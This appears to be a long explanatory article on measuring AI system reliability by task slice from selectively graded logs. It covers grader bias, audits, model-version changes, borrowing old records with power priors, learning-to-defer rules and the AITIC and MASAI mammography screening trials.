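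Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem called verification bias. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, doctors order a definitive test for only some patients, and a system's accuracy on those patients may not hold for the rest.

The same thing can happen when people review an AI system's work. Suppose a law firm's AI assistant drafts 1,000 letters about contracts and 1,000 about tax. A lawyer discards the drafts that look wrong and sends the others. The log records whether anyone later found a mistake, but only for the letters that were sent.

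| | Contracts | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Sound drafts, out of 1,000 | 900 | 600 |
| Drafts the lawyer sent | 900 | 600 |
| Sound drafts among those sent | 880 | 550 |
| True success rate | 90% | 60% |
| Success rate in the log | 97.8% | 91.7% |

The lawyer's judgement has reduced a 30-point gap to 6 points. If the firm required 90% accuracy before sending drafts unread, it would approve tax letters, even though two in five are faulty.

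Recording the discarded drafts would show how uncertain the success rate is. Nobody knows how many of the 400 discarded tax drafts were sound, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 55%, if none were, to 95%, if all were. For contracts, the range is 88% to 98%. The width of each range is the share of drafts that the lawyer discarded, so the log is least informative about the subject where the lawyer discards the largest share.

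The usual correction for an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to underrepresented cases. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that this often fails when decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, even if the log includes everything the decision-maker knew. If lawyers discard every draft that cites a repealed tax rule, for example, the log has no outcomes for such drafts to reweight. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' consistency to fill in some of the missing outcomes. The firm could count a draft as a failure if its lawyers would reliably discard it, but if they were all wrong to discard it, the log would count a good draft as a failure.

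### Grading failures more often than successes

Even if reviewers see every kind of case, they may see a disproportionate share of failures, because complaints and flags attract their attention. Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of cases in a slice, and a failure is twice as likely as a success to be graded. About 67% of graded cases will then be successes. Collecting more grades narrows the interval around this estimate but doesn't correct the bias. With 20 successes in 30 grades, the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 81%, which just includes the true rate. With 200 successes in 300 grades, it runs from 61% to 72% and excludes the true rate.

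Kawano and colleagues sampled the rated conversations in PRISM so that responses users had rejected were about twice as likely to be included as responses they had chosen. They then calculated averages for the 63 slices as if the samples were random. The averages stayed biased as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true averages far less than 95% of the time.

Selection was weak at the smallest sample size, 5% of the responses, with a correlation of only about 0.03 between a response's rating and whether it was in the sample. The resulting bias was still as large as that of a typical online survey panel of volunteers.

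Prediction-powered estimation doesn't solve this, because its correction for the judge's error will be wrong if the human-graded cases are unrepresentative. In PRISM, users rated the responses they chose about 28 points higher than the others, but the judge scored them only about 5 points higher, so its scores couldn't compensate for a sample with too few chosen responses.

Grading can also favour some slices over others. In Anthropic's coding data, people in management occupations had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. They may be good at directing an agent, but Anthropic notes that they may also be more likely to confirm they got what they asked for. Among sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software occupations and 29% for everyone else, but the rates of at least partial success were almost the same, at 89%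 and 88%. A firm that counted only verified successes could mistake differences in how people check the work for differences in the agent's performance.

### A grader that is weaker in one subject

Even if every case gets a grade, the grader may be less accurate on some slices. Let p be the system's true success rate on a slice, s the share of sound answers that a judge model passes, and f the share of faulty answers that it passes. The recorded success rate is then

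p × s + (1 − p) × f

The table applies this to three subjects at the law firm.

| Subject | True success rate | Sound answers passed | Faulty answers passed | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 90% | 95% | 10% | 86.5% |
| Tax | 60% | 95% | 70% | 85% |
| Employment | 90% | 75% | 10% | 68.5% |

The judge lacks the knowledge of tax law to catch most errors, so tax law, the system's worst subject, looks almost as good as its best. In employment law, the judge rejects a quarter of the sound answers, perhaps because of their format, so the system appears weak there when it isn't.

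How much this matters in practice depends on the judge and the slices, since a judge can be reliable for one set of slices and misleading for another, even on the same conversations. The judge in Kawano and colleagues' study, gpt-5-nano, predicted individual ratings poorly, with a correlation of 0.40. But when scores were averaged for each combination of model and conversation type, the correlation with users' average ratings was 0.93, so the judge was a good guide to which combinations satisfied users most. An analyst who used the same scores to compare chosen and rejected responses would have missed most of the difference between them.

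The success rates in the Economic Index are Claude's own assessments, so they also depend on how accurately Claude judges success. Appel and colleagues compared Claude's classifications of chats with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and checked the API classifications using internal and synthetic data. They acknowledge that neither set fully represents real traffic, and describe the measures as directionally accurate rather than exact. Such small checks can't establish that Claude is an equally accurate judge in every subject.

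The judge was Sonnet 4.5, which had also produced most of the work. A model that gets a tax question wrong because it lacks knowledge of the rule will probably mark the wrong answer correct when it grades it. Failures are therefore most likely to go uncounted in the subjects where the model's knowledge is weakest. This may partly explain why the drop between simple and college-level requests was only 4 points.

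A log can't reveal such errors without outside evidence. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* similarly argues that observational data alone can't show whether a gap between patient groups is real or comes from biased labels. Finding out usually takes experts in the field, and sometimes a dedicated experiment.

### Random audits

The most direct way to fix selective grading is to grade a random sample from every slice, including drafts that people discarded. Kawano and colleagues recommend basing any disaggregated evaluation on such a sample, because selectively graded cases alone can't show how they were selected or whether a correction has worked. They cite Pinterest, which uses a daily random sample to estimate how much content breaks its rules.

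A firm can still grade a larger share of the cases that drew complaints if it records each case's chance of selection. Suppose a slice has 1,000 cases, 100 of which drew complaints. The firm grades all 100 and finds 60 successes, then grades a random 90 of the other 900 and finds 81. Each of those 90 stands for ten cases, so the estimated success rate is (60 + 81 × 10)/1,000 = 87%. Pooling the 190 grades without these weights would have given 74%.

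Auditing mainly takes up experts' time. Telling a success rate of 80% from a standard of 90% takes 86 grades per slice, or 1,720 for 20 slices. At ten minutes each, that is nearly 290 hours. The firm may only need to audit the slices where it is about to give the system more freedom.

### Assigning some tasks at random

An audit can't show how the system would do on tasks that nobody gives it. To find out, the firm has to send the system a random sample of all the work in a slice, regardless of what staff would have preferred. This also keeps results coming in from slices that the firm has otherwise handed back to people.

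If the system succeeds on 60% of the tasks in a slice and staff succeed on 95%, a trial of 100 tasks will produce about 35 more failures than if staff had done the work. The firm can prevent these by having a person do the same tasks and using only the person's work, but it then pays for both. Running the two in parallel also doesn't show how well staff would correct the system in normal use.

A log can record some outcomes only if a particular decision was made. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes working with a company that wanted to know whether AI could improve its lending decisions. The company had no repayment data for applicants its loan officers had turned down, so it couldn't tell what would happen if an AI system approved them. It could find out by approving some of them at random, but it would have to bear the losses.

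In a safer trial, people make every decision. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses two groups of human decision-makers, such as loan officers following stricter or more lenient rules. Suppose the lender randomly assigns applications to the groups, and an AI system working alone would approve 60% of all applications. The table shows the outcomes of applications that the officers approved and the AI system would also approve, as shares of all applications each group received.

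| Officers | Repaid | Defaulted | AI system would approve, but officers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 38% | 2% | 20% |
| Lenient | 35% | 10% | 15% |

Because both groups received the same mix of applications, at least 38% of all applications must be ones that the AI system would approve and the borrower would repay, and at least 10% must be ones that it would approve and the borrower would default on. It would approve another 12% whose outcomes remain uncertain, a smaller share than with either group alone. If the AI system made the decisions, between 17% and 37% of the loans it approved would end in default. That range is still wide, but the lender can calculate it without letting the AI system make any decisions.

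Lakkaraju and colleagues also use differences between decision-makers. Their method, contraction, starts with the cases that the most lenient person approved, since these include the most outcomes. The model then rejects the riskiest of them until it approves as few cases as a stricter person does, and the analyst compares its failure rate with that person's. At the law firm, the lawyer who sends almost every draft would have the most useful record.

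### Checking the judge in each slice

People can check a judge model by grading separate random samples of the answers it passed and the answers it failed, without seeing its verdicts. In the law firm's example, the judge passes 85% of tax answers, but only 67% of those are sound. Of the 15% it fails, 20% are sound. The true success rate is therefore 0.85 × 67% + 0.15 × 20%, or about 60%.

The firm has to check the judge against human grades in each subject separately. Among 50 tax answers that the judge passed, a tax lawyer would find about 16 faulty ones, while 50 passed contract answers would probably include one or none. A check on contracts alone would make the judge look excellent, and a check on all subjects together would give an average that might not apply to any of them. Checking 50 passed and 50 failed answers from each of 20 subjects would take 2,000 human grades, but the firm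 can reduce the cost by reusing grades from a random audit.

Human grading works better for some tasks than others. Anthropic warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. A later result, such as whether the code is still in use after a month, might be a better measure. Anthropic can't observe that from its transcripts, but the firm that asked for the code usually can.

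## Does a record hold for a new version or a new kind of task?

Even an unbiased log describes only the system that produced it and the kinds of task it contains. Vendors release new models and retire old ones, so a firm can easily have a long record for a version it no longer uses and almost none for the one it uses now.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how much changes when a model is upgraded. They compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 questions. Of these, 500 tested graduate-level knowledge, 100 were olympiad mathematics problems and 300 tested whether a model follows exact instructions. Each model attempted every question 50 times with the same settings.

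Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably better or worse only if two models' success rates on it differed by at least 20 percentage points (ten attempts in 50) and the difference was statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. To check for false alarms, they pooled the two models' 100 attempts at each question, split them at random into two sets of 50 and reclassified every question. They did this 1,000 times for each comparison, and in at least 950 of those shuffles no question counted as changed.

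| Upgrade | Test | Change in total (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
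| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

On every test, each upgrade made the model better at some questions and worse at others. Even where the total score rose, the new version did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions. These shares are probably higher than a firm would see in ordinary work, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had mixed results. They rejected MMLU-Pro, a popular academic test, because only 2 of 30 trial questions gave mixed results for any of the three models.

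Trying each question once per model would have measured these changes inaccurately. Xu and Wu drew one attempt at random for each question and model. Across the nine comparisons, 175 questions went from right to wrong in those single attempts, but performance was reliably worse on only 87 of them and reliably better on 8. The single attempts also missed 115 of the 202 reliable declines.

### One upgrade, two verdicts

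The 3.9-point fall in instruction following depends on how strictly a program checks the answers. The test has an official strict score and a loose one, which ignores certain differences in surface format. Under strict scoring, GPT-5.5 got 64.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 60.7%. Under loose scoring, both got about 69.7%, a fall of 0.04 points.

A firm whose software reads the model's output should use the strict score, since an answer in the wrong format may stop the software from working. If a person reads the output, the loose score is probably a better guide. But Xu and Wu classified individual questions only under strict scoring, so equal loose totals don't rule out gains on some questions and losses on others.

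### Slices change less than single tasks

The record for a large slice may hold up better after an upgrade than the record for a single task, because gains and losses within the slice partly cancel. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, results changed reliably on 13.2% of the knowledge questions, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 points on the 180 science questions and 3.8 points on the 135 engineering questions. It fell by 3.2 points on the 57 medical questions, although overall accuracy rose. Accuracy in law rose by 24 points, but on only six questions. So a firm with varied engineering work could treat the old success rate as a rough guide, but a firm that sends the same few requests every day should retest each one.

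Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five upgrades of small open models to see whether they could predict which old successes an upgrade would break. On a multiple-choice test, the old model had usually been less confident about the answers that the upgrade broke, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing. On one set of programming problems, the AUROCs were only 0.44 to 0.64. The new model's confidence gave AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85 on the multiple-choice test, but only among questions the old model was known to have answered correctly. Without that knowledge, the range fell to 0.59 to 0.63.

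Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Of the three cases they describe, only one gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a test with 164 problems. In the other two, the old model also got some answers wrong that the new one would have got right.

An upgrade can change other parts of a system while leaving the language model the same. Many systems use a separate program, called a retriever, to find documents for the model to read, and *RAGFlip* (2026) examines how replacing only the retriever can make results worse on particular queries. A log should therefore record the version of the whole system.

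### Carrying an old record forward

The safest response to an upgrade is to run a random sample of stored tasks from each slice on the new version and grade the results. Until there are enough of them, the firm can add the old record at a reduced weight. Statisticians do this in clinical trials with a method called the power prior, which treats each old case as a fraction of a new one. If the old version succeeded on S of N cases and the new one on s of n, the estimate is

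(s + aS) / (n + aN)

where the weight a lies between 0 and 1. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) derives this formula for success rates when there is almost no other prior information.

Suppose the old version succeeded on 180 of 200 cases in a slice, and the new one has succeeded on 6 of its first 10. With a weight of 0.1, the old record counts as 18 successes in 20 cases, so the combined estimate is 24 of 30, or 80%. At full weight, the estimate is 186 of 210, or 89%. Ignoring the old record gives 60%, with a Wilson interval from 31% to 83%.

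The choice of weight therefore matters a great deal. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, works out which weight gives the best predictions on average. For a success rate, it is approximately

a = 1 / (2ND + 1)

where D measures how far the true rate has moved. If the rate was p and is now q,

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

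If the rate hasn't changed, D is zero and the old cases should get full weight. The table shows the formula's results for an old rate of 90%.

| True rate on the new version | Weight for 200 old cases | 200 old cases count as | 2,000 old cases count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0.37 | 74 | 110 |
| 82.5% | 0.10 | 20 | 22 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 2 | 2 |

So a weight of 0.1 on 200 cases makes sense if the firm expects the rate to have moved by about seven points. The last column shows that a longer old log soon stops helping. If the rate has moved that far, even a million old cases provide no more information than about 22 new ones.

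The firm can't calculate D directly, because D depends on the new rate, which is what the firm wants to find out. Reznik suggests estimating D from the spread among several earlier data sets, and a firm could use the records of earlier versions for this. If the rates in its slices typically changed by three points at past upgrades, it could justify a weight of about 0.37. The estimate needn't be precise, because doubling the best weight makes predictions only slightly worse.

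The new results also help show how much weight the old record deserves. If the true success rate were still 90%, the system would succeed on 6 or fewer of 10 cases only 1.3% of the time, so even a weight of 0.1 may be too high in this example. This evidence is weaker if the firm noticed the slice only because it was the worst of many. *From priors to performance* (2026) describes "dynamic" methods that set the weight from the agreement between old and new data, but ten cases provide little data for this.

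Different parts of the log may need different weights. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data*, a 2026 review, covers methods that give each older data set its own weight, so GPT-5.5's record could count for more than GPT-5.4's. The weights could also differ between slices if earlier upgrades changed performance on some kinds of work more than others.

It's often simpler to ask which weights would change the decision. If the firm requires 95%, the slice fails at every weight. If it requires 85%, the slice passes only at a weight of 0.25 or more, which assumes the true rate has moved by at most about four points. That assumption is hard to defend given six successes in ten, so the firm should grade more cases before relying on the new version.

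### Gaps between known tasks

A new kind of task has no old record to discount. The economist Joshua Gans offers a way to think about such tasks. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines all tasks arranged along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI system knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. The true answer wanders randomly along the line, so the estimates become less reliable further from a known point. In a gap of length X, at distance d from one end, the expected squared error is

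d(X − d)/X

This is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, where it is X/4. Averaged over the gap, it is X/6, so a gap four times as long has four times the average error.

Users also meet long gaps more often than a simple average suggests. Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. If one span is 2 metres and the next is 8, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing covers 20% of the distance on the short span and 80% on the long one, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the known points are scattered completely at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap.

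A test with one question per gap would therefore make the system look better than it is in use. It would also reward small improvements as much as large ones. Adding a pylon in the middle of the long span lowers the experienced average from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while adding it in the middle of the short span lowers that average only to 6.6. The plain average falls from 5 metres to 3.3 in both cases.

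### How slowly can a user learn the map?

Gans then asks how quickly a user could learn where a system is reliable. The user tests it on one task at a time, always choosing the task about whose reliability they are least certain, and each test also tells them something about similar tasks. After t tests, the largest remaining uncertainty (as a variance) is at most

4σ²γ/(t − t₀)

where σ² is the noise in a single test, t₀ is the number of tests needed to bring the uncertainty down to that noise, and γ is the most information that t tests could provide. If tasks differ in many ways, γ grows almost as fast as t, and the bound falls slowly. For a reliability map as rough as the true answers in Gans's model, halving the bound takes about 4 times as many tests if tasks differ along one dimension, and about 64 times as many if they differ along five.

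The formula is an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains, so it guarantees a minimum rate of learning. It doesn't prove that a user can't learn faster, although Gans calls it a speed limit. Real users may well learn more slowly than the minimum, since few seek out the tasks they trust least. If people only delegate tasks they already consider safe, they may never notice that a new version has improved at others.

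Some of the model's other assumptions conflict with the evidence. Gans's calculation of the inspection paradox assumes that tasks arrive evenly along the line. But people choose what to delegate, as the Claude data in the previous section suggest, and developers probably have more training data for common kinds of work. If 80% of tasks fell on the 2-metre span, the experienced average would be 3.2 metres, better than the plain average of 5. So the paradox is a good reason to weight slices by actual use, but not to assume that users always face more risk than a benchmark suggests.

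Gans also assumes that an upgrade never makes the system worse at any task, so whatever was safe before remains safe. Xu and Wu's results contradict this for all three upgrades they studied.

Local failures may also have sources other than distance from known examples. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks on an artificial task in which a total counts as low up to 12, high from 24, and neutral in between. The networks' average error was tiny, but the cases they put in the wrong category were concentrated near the cut-offs. There, a small mistake in the total changes the category, however many similar examples the network has seen. These networks were far smaller than a language model, so the result only suggests where to look. A firm whose work involves thresholds, such as a tax that applies above a certain income, could treat cases close to the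 threshold as a separate slice.

### Estimating a slice with no cases

A firm can estimate the success rate on a slice with no records if that slice shares properties with others in the log. Suppose a system reads 96% of typed English invoices correctly, 56% of handwritten English ones and 90% of typed Italian ones. The log has no handwritten Italian invoices, but the firm is about to receive some.

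The estimate depends on how the two weaknesses combine. If Italian always lowers the rate by six points, the estimate is 56 − 6 = 50%. If handwriting and Italian each add a fixed amount of difficulty in the Rasch formula, the odds multiply, and the estimate is 32%. If only the harder of the two properties matters, it is 56%. All three rules fit the existing log perfectly, so we can't tell from it which is right. The choice hardly matters here to a firm that requires 95%, but it would matter to one that needs 50% for a searchable archive.

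With more slices, the firm can test its rule by hiding a slice it has data for, predicting that slice from the others and comparing the prediction with the real rate. Repeating this for every slice shows the typical error. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 5 points around the true rates, the firm should allow about 10 points either way for an empty slice. More cases in the other slices won't narrow that range much, because the error comes mainly from differences between slices.

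Predictions are safer between known slices than beyond them. If a log covers difficulty levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, the success rate at level 4 probably lies between the rates at levels 3 and 5, but the rate at level 6 could be much lower than at level 5. Slices that look unrelated can place the same demands on a system, so results on one can help predict results on another. ADeLe's difficulty scales predicted success on new benchmarks, though less well than on familiar ones. A domain-level predictor, such as the average success rate of other AI systems on the new kind of work, can also help. In the shrinkage formula, the estimate for an empty slice comes entirely from such predictors.

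### Matching capabilities to jobs

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-step method that uses shared demands to judge whether an AI system suits a job it has never done.

1. Profile the system. As in ADeLe, language models rate the demands of benchmark questions, here 19,535 of them, on capabilities such as planning, language and social cognition. A statistical model then estimates the system's level on eight groups of capabilities from the questions it got right and wrong.
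2. Describe the work. Employees choose the five most important activities in their jobs and divide 100 points among the five capabilities that matter most for each.
3. Combine the two. The suitability score for an activity is an average of the system's capability levels, weighted by the employees' points.

Prunty and colleagues tested the first step on 20 simulated systems with known capabilities. The estimated profiles closely matched the true patterns of strengths and weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.92. But the researchers generated the simulated answers with the same statistical model they used to analyse them. The test therefore shows that the method works if the statistical model is right, but not that real AI systems behave like that model.

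They also profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI and analysed answers from 410 employees. Employees recruited through companies described the activities in similar ways to those recruited through a website, so the second step seems reasonably consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on all 18 activities, and the ranking of the systems barely changed across activities. This ranking may help a firm choose a system, but it gives little information about where that system stops being reliable.

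Nobody has yet compared the suitability scores with success on real work. The connection is probably loose, because the employees rated how important each capability is to a task, not how much of it the task needs. Planning may be the most important capability for both arranging a meeting and scheduling a factory, but scheduling a factory takes far more of it. Averaging can also hide a disqualifying weakness. If language and planning have equal weight, a system at level 6 in language and level 1 in planning scores 3.5, the same as a system at 3.5 in both, even if level 1 planning is too poor for the job.

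Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't give a probability of success, and recommend using them to choose what to pilot. A pilot can be fairly small if the aim is to catch a serious weakness, since 24 graded tasks are usually enough to distinguish a 70% success rate from a 90% one.

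## Can a sliced record decide when a person should take over?

A pilot gives a firm success rates for its AI system. If the firm has the same figures for its staff, it can work out who should do the tasks in each slice. Let p be the system's success rate on a slice, h the person's, L the cost of a mistake and c the cost of the person's time on one task. An average task then costs the firm (1 − p)L if the system does it and (1 − h)L + c if the person does it, leaving aside the system's running costs, which are usually small. The firm should defer when

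(1 − p)L > (1 − h)L + c

or, after rearranging, when

p < h − c/L

The right-hand side is the level the system has to reach on that slice, so the rule also sets the competence boundary. As long as the choice on one slice doesn't affect the others, picking the option with the lower loss on each slice gives the lowest total loss.

For example, take a law firm where 80% of tasks are routine and 20% are complex.

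| | Routine tasks | Complex tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system does everything | 97% | 70% | 91.6% |
| People do everything | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| System does routine tasks, people do complex ones | 97% | 85% | 94.6% |

A manager who saw only the totals would give the system all the work. Giving 200 of 1,000 tasks to people instead reduces mistakes from 84 to 54.

If a mistake costs L = $400, passing a complex task to a lawyer saves 0.15 × $400 = $60 on average, so the firm should do it if the lawyer's time, c, costs less than $60. At c = $50 per task, the system would need a success rate of 85 − 12.5 = 72.5% to keep the complex tasks, but its rate is 70%. If a mistake cost only $300, the system would need about 68% and should keep them.

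Once the firm splits the work, the totals become even more misleading, because the log will show the system at 97% and people at 85%, although people are 15 points better at the complex tasks.

### When the estimate rests on 20 cases

The 70% may come from only 14 successes in 20 cases, which gives a Wilson interval of 48% to 85%. The firm could defer whenever the observed rate is below the required level or, more cautiously, whenever the lower end of the interval is. If people's time costs almost nothing, the required level is 85%, and the firm defers under both rules. If a lawyer's time costs $80 and a mistake costs $400, the required level is 65%, and the firm defers only under the more cautious rule.

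The table compares the two approaches for slices of 20 cases, a required level of 85% and no charge for people's time. The average loss is how many percentage points of success the firm gives up by sometimes making the wrong choice.

| True success rate | System keeps the tasks, using the observed rate | Average loss | System keeps the tasks, using the lower bound | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
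| 70% | 11% of the time | 1.6 points | Never | 0 |
| 95% | 98% of the time | 0.2 points | Never | 10 points |

Using the lower bound with 20 cases means always deferring, because even 20 successes out of 20 give a lower bound of only 84%. A system with 57 successes in 60 would pass, with a lower bound of 86%. If these were the only two kinds of slice, using the lower bound would give better results on average only if at least six in seven slices were weak.

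So caution has large drawbacks when there are few cases, and average accuracy alone seldom justifies it. A better argument for the lower bound is that when a person takes over unnecessarily, their work can show the firm that the system would have been right, whereas nobody may notice if the system keeps tasks it does badly.

The person's success rate is uncertain too, and few firms measure it. Seventeen successes in 20 give a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 95%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 70% and 85%, a firm would need about 120 graded tasks from the system and 120 from its staff.

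### Learning a rule for each task

A slice rule treats all complex tasks alike, even though the system may be better at some and people at others. If the firm could always tell in advance whether the system or a person would be right, and the two made mistakes independently, the success rate would be 98.9% instead of 94.6%. No real rule could come close to that, because much of the difference between them on individual tasks is luck. This is also why choosing a model for each software issue gained so little. But some of the difference may come from task properties that nobody has used to define a slice.

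Researchers had long studied classifiers that can decline to answer at a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 per refusal and 1 per mistake, a classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. But a fixed penalty doesn't account for how good the person is at each kind of case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced it with the person's actual loss on each case and called the method learning to defer. In their example, a system that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment should still answer, despite its uncertainty, if the doctor is even worse at detecting them.

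In the simplest version, the system gives each case a score from 0 to 1 and has two thresholds. It answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and passes the cases in between to a person. A more flexible version also uses the details of the case, since a person's accuracy may vary in ways the score doesn't reflect. Madras and colleagues found that learning to defer could make the combined decisions more accurate and fairer, but they simulated the human decision-makers because real decision data were hard to obtain.

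Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best rule when all mistakes are equally bad and the person's time isn't counted. The system should defer when the person is at least as likely to be right about the case as the system's best answer is. This is the slice rule with c = 0, applied to a single task.

To learn the rule, they add "defer" to the classifier's list of possible answers. The classifier divides a total of 1 among all the answers, and training reduces

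−log q(correct answer) − r × log q(defer)

where q is the share an answer receives, and r is 1 if the person got the training case right and 0 if not. When the person was wrong, the second term disappears and only the correct answer earns credit. When the person was right, deferring earns credit too. If training works perfectly, the shares are proportional to the chances of success. With a 70% chance for the system's best answer and 85% for the person, the best answer gets 0.70/1.85 = 38% and "defer" gets 0.85/1.85 = 46%, so the system defers.

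Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets the classifier concentrate on cases that people find hard. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with a classifier that can separate cases only with a straight line and a person who handles the larger of two groups perfectly. If the classifier is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. Training it with the deferral rule leaves the larger group to the person, so the classifier only has to fit the smaller one. A firm that buys access to a language model usually can't retrain the model this way, so the firm can train only the deferral rule.

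A rule that decides task by task needs more detailed data than one that decides slice by slice. Every training case must include the input, the correct answer and the person's answer. A slice rule needs only the system's and the person's success rates on each slice, and these can be measured on different tasks if both sets of tasks are typical of the slice. But even if no label records the language, a learned task rule might detect that the system fails on Hungarian invoices. It might also learn a shortcut, as the pneumothorax network did with chest drains.

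The slice rule is much easier to inspect than a learned rule. With 20 slices, it is a table with 20 rows. A manager can look up why a German lease went to a lawyer, see how many cases that row is based on and change the row. A learned rule produces a number for each lease, usually without a reason anyone can check. To find out where it goes wrong, an analyst has to slice the record of its deferrals and mistakes, so even a firm that defers task by task needs a disaggregated track record.

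### Deferring by the system's own score

A rule that uses only the AI system's score falls between these two approaches. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes CoDoC, which Google DeepMind and Google Research developed for medical images. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI system's score from 0 (certain there is no disease) to 1 (certain there is), the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis, for instance from a biopsy. A few hundred cases are typically enough, and CoDoC doesn't need the images or access to the AI system's internals.

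From these cases, CoDoC estimates the difference in accuracy between the system and clinicians at each score. If the scores are accurate, the system is right 99% of the time when it clears patients with a score of 0.01, and a clinician who raises false alarms on 3% of healthy people would do worse. At 0.5, the system is right half the time, and almost any clinician would do better. CoDoC therefore accepts the system's answer when the score is very low or very high, and sends cases in the middle to a clinician. In effect, it slices the record by score, using a smooth curve instead of separate groups.

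On a large set of past UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual clinical process without missing more cancers. In simulations, it cut the number of cases clinicians had to read by two thirds. With chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial AI systems.

All these results come from historical records. The clinicians had read the images before CoDoC existed, so they didn't know that an AI system had found a case difficult or had handled the easier ones. Dvijotham and Cemgil acknowledge that clinicians may behave differently when they work with an AI system.

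### Two screening trials

Large trials have since tested routing in breast cancer screening. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports on AITIC, a Spanish trial with 31,301 women. Every examination went through two processes in parallel. In the standard process, two radiologists read it independently. In the other, an AI system cleared the examinations it rated low risk without any human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the system's help.

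The AI process reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It found 15.2% more cancers (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%), an increase from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which is about seven more women recalled for each additional cancer found. Allegretto writes that the recall rate met the trial's standard of non-inferiority, but according to the trial's abstract it did not.

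Leaving an examination unread can't reveal a cancer that two radiologists would have missed. The extra cancers must therefore have been found in the examinations that people still read, probably because the system highlighted suspicious areas. The rise in detection doesn't show that clearing the other examinations was harmless, because a net gain of 1 cancer per 1,000 women could be 1.2 found with the system's help minus 0.2 missed among the cleared examinations.

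The results also differed between the two types of imaging, so the overall figures don't describe either one well. With ordinary digital mammography, the AI process found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays taken from several angles, the detection and recall rates stayed about the same. The workload fell by a similar amount for each (62.1% and 65.5%). A clinic that uses tomosynthesis might therefore expect to save time with little other change, while one that uses ordinary mammography would have to weigh the extra cancers found against the extra recalls.

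The Swedish MASAI trial used a more cautious rule, in which a person read every examination. The AI system scored each one's risk from 1 to 10. According to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The makers calibrated the system to give each score to about a tenth of examinations. That implies an average of 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2. This 45% reduction fits the 44% reduction in workload reported in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

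*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to this process or to standard double reading. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In the two years after screening, doctors diagnosed 1.55 further cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. The ratio of these rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could be due to chance, but the upper end was just within the trial's limit of 1.20.

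MASAI is good evidence that a second radiologist can safely skip most examinations when the first has AI support. It doesn't test leaving an examination to the system alone.

### One score, different patients

Both trials routed examinations by the system's risk score rather than by a record of its success in each subdomain. Routing by score works well if a given score means the same thing for every kind of patient.

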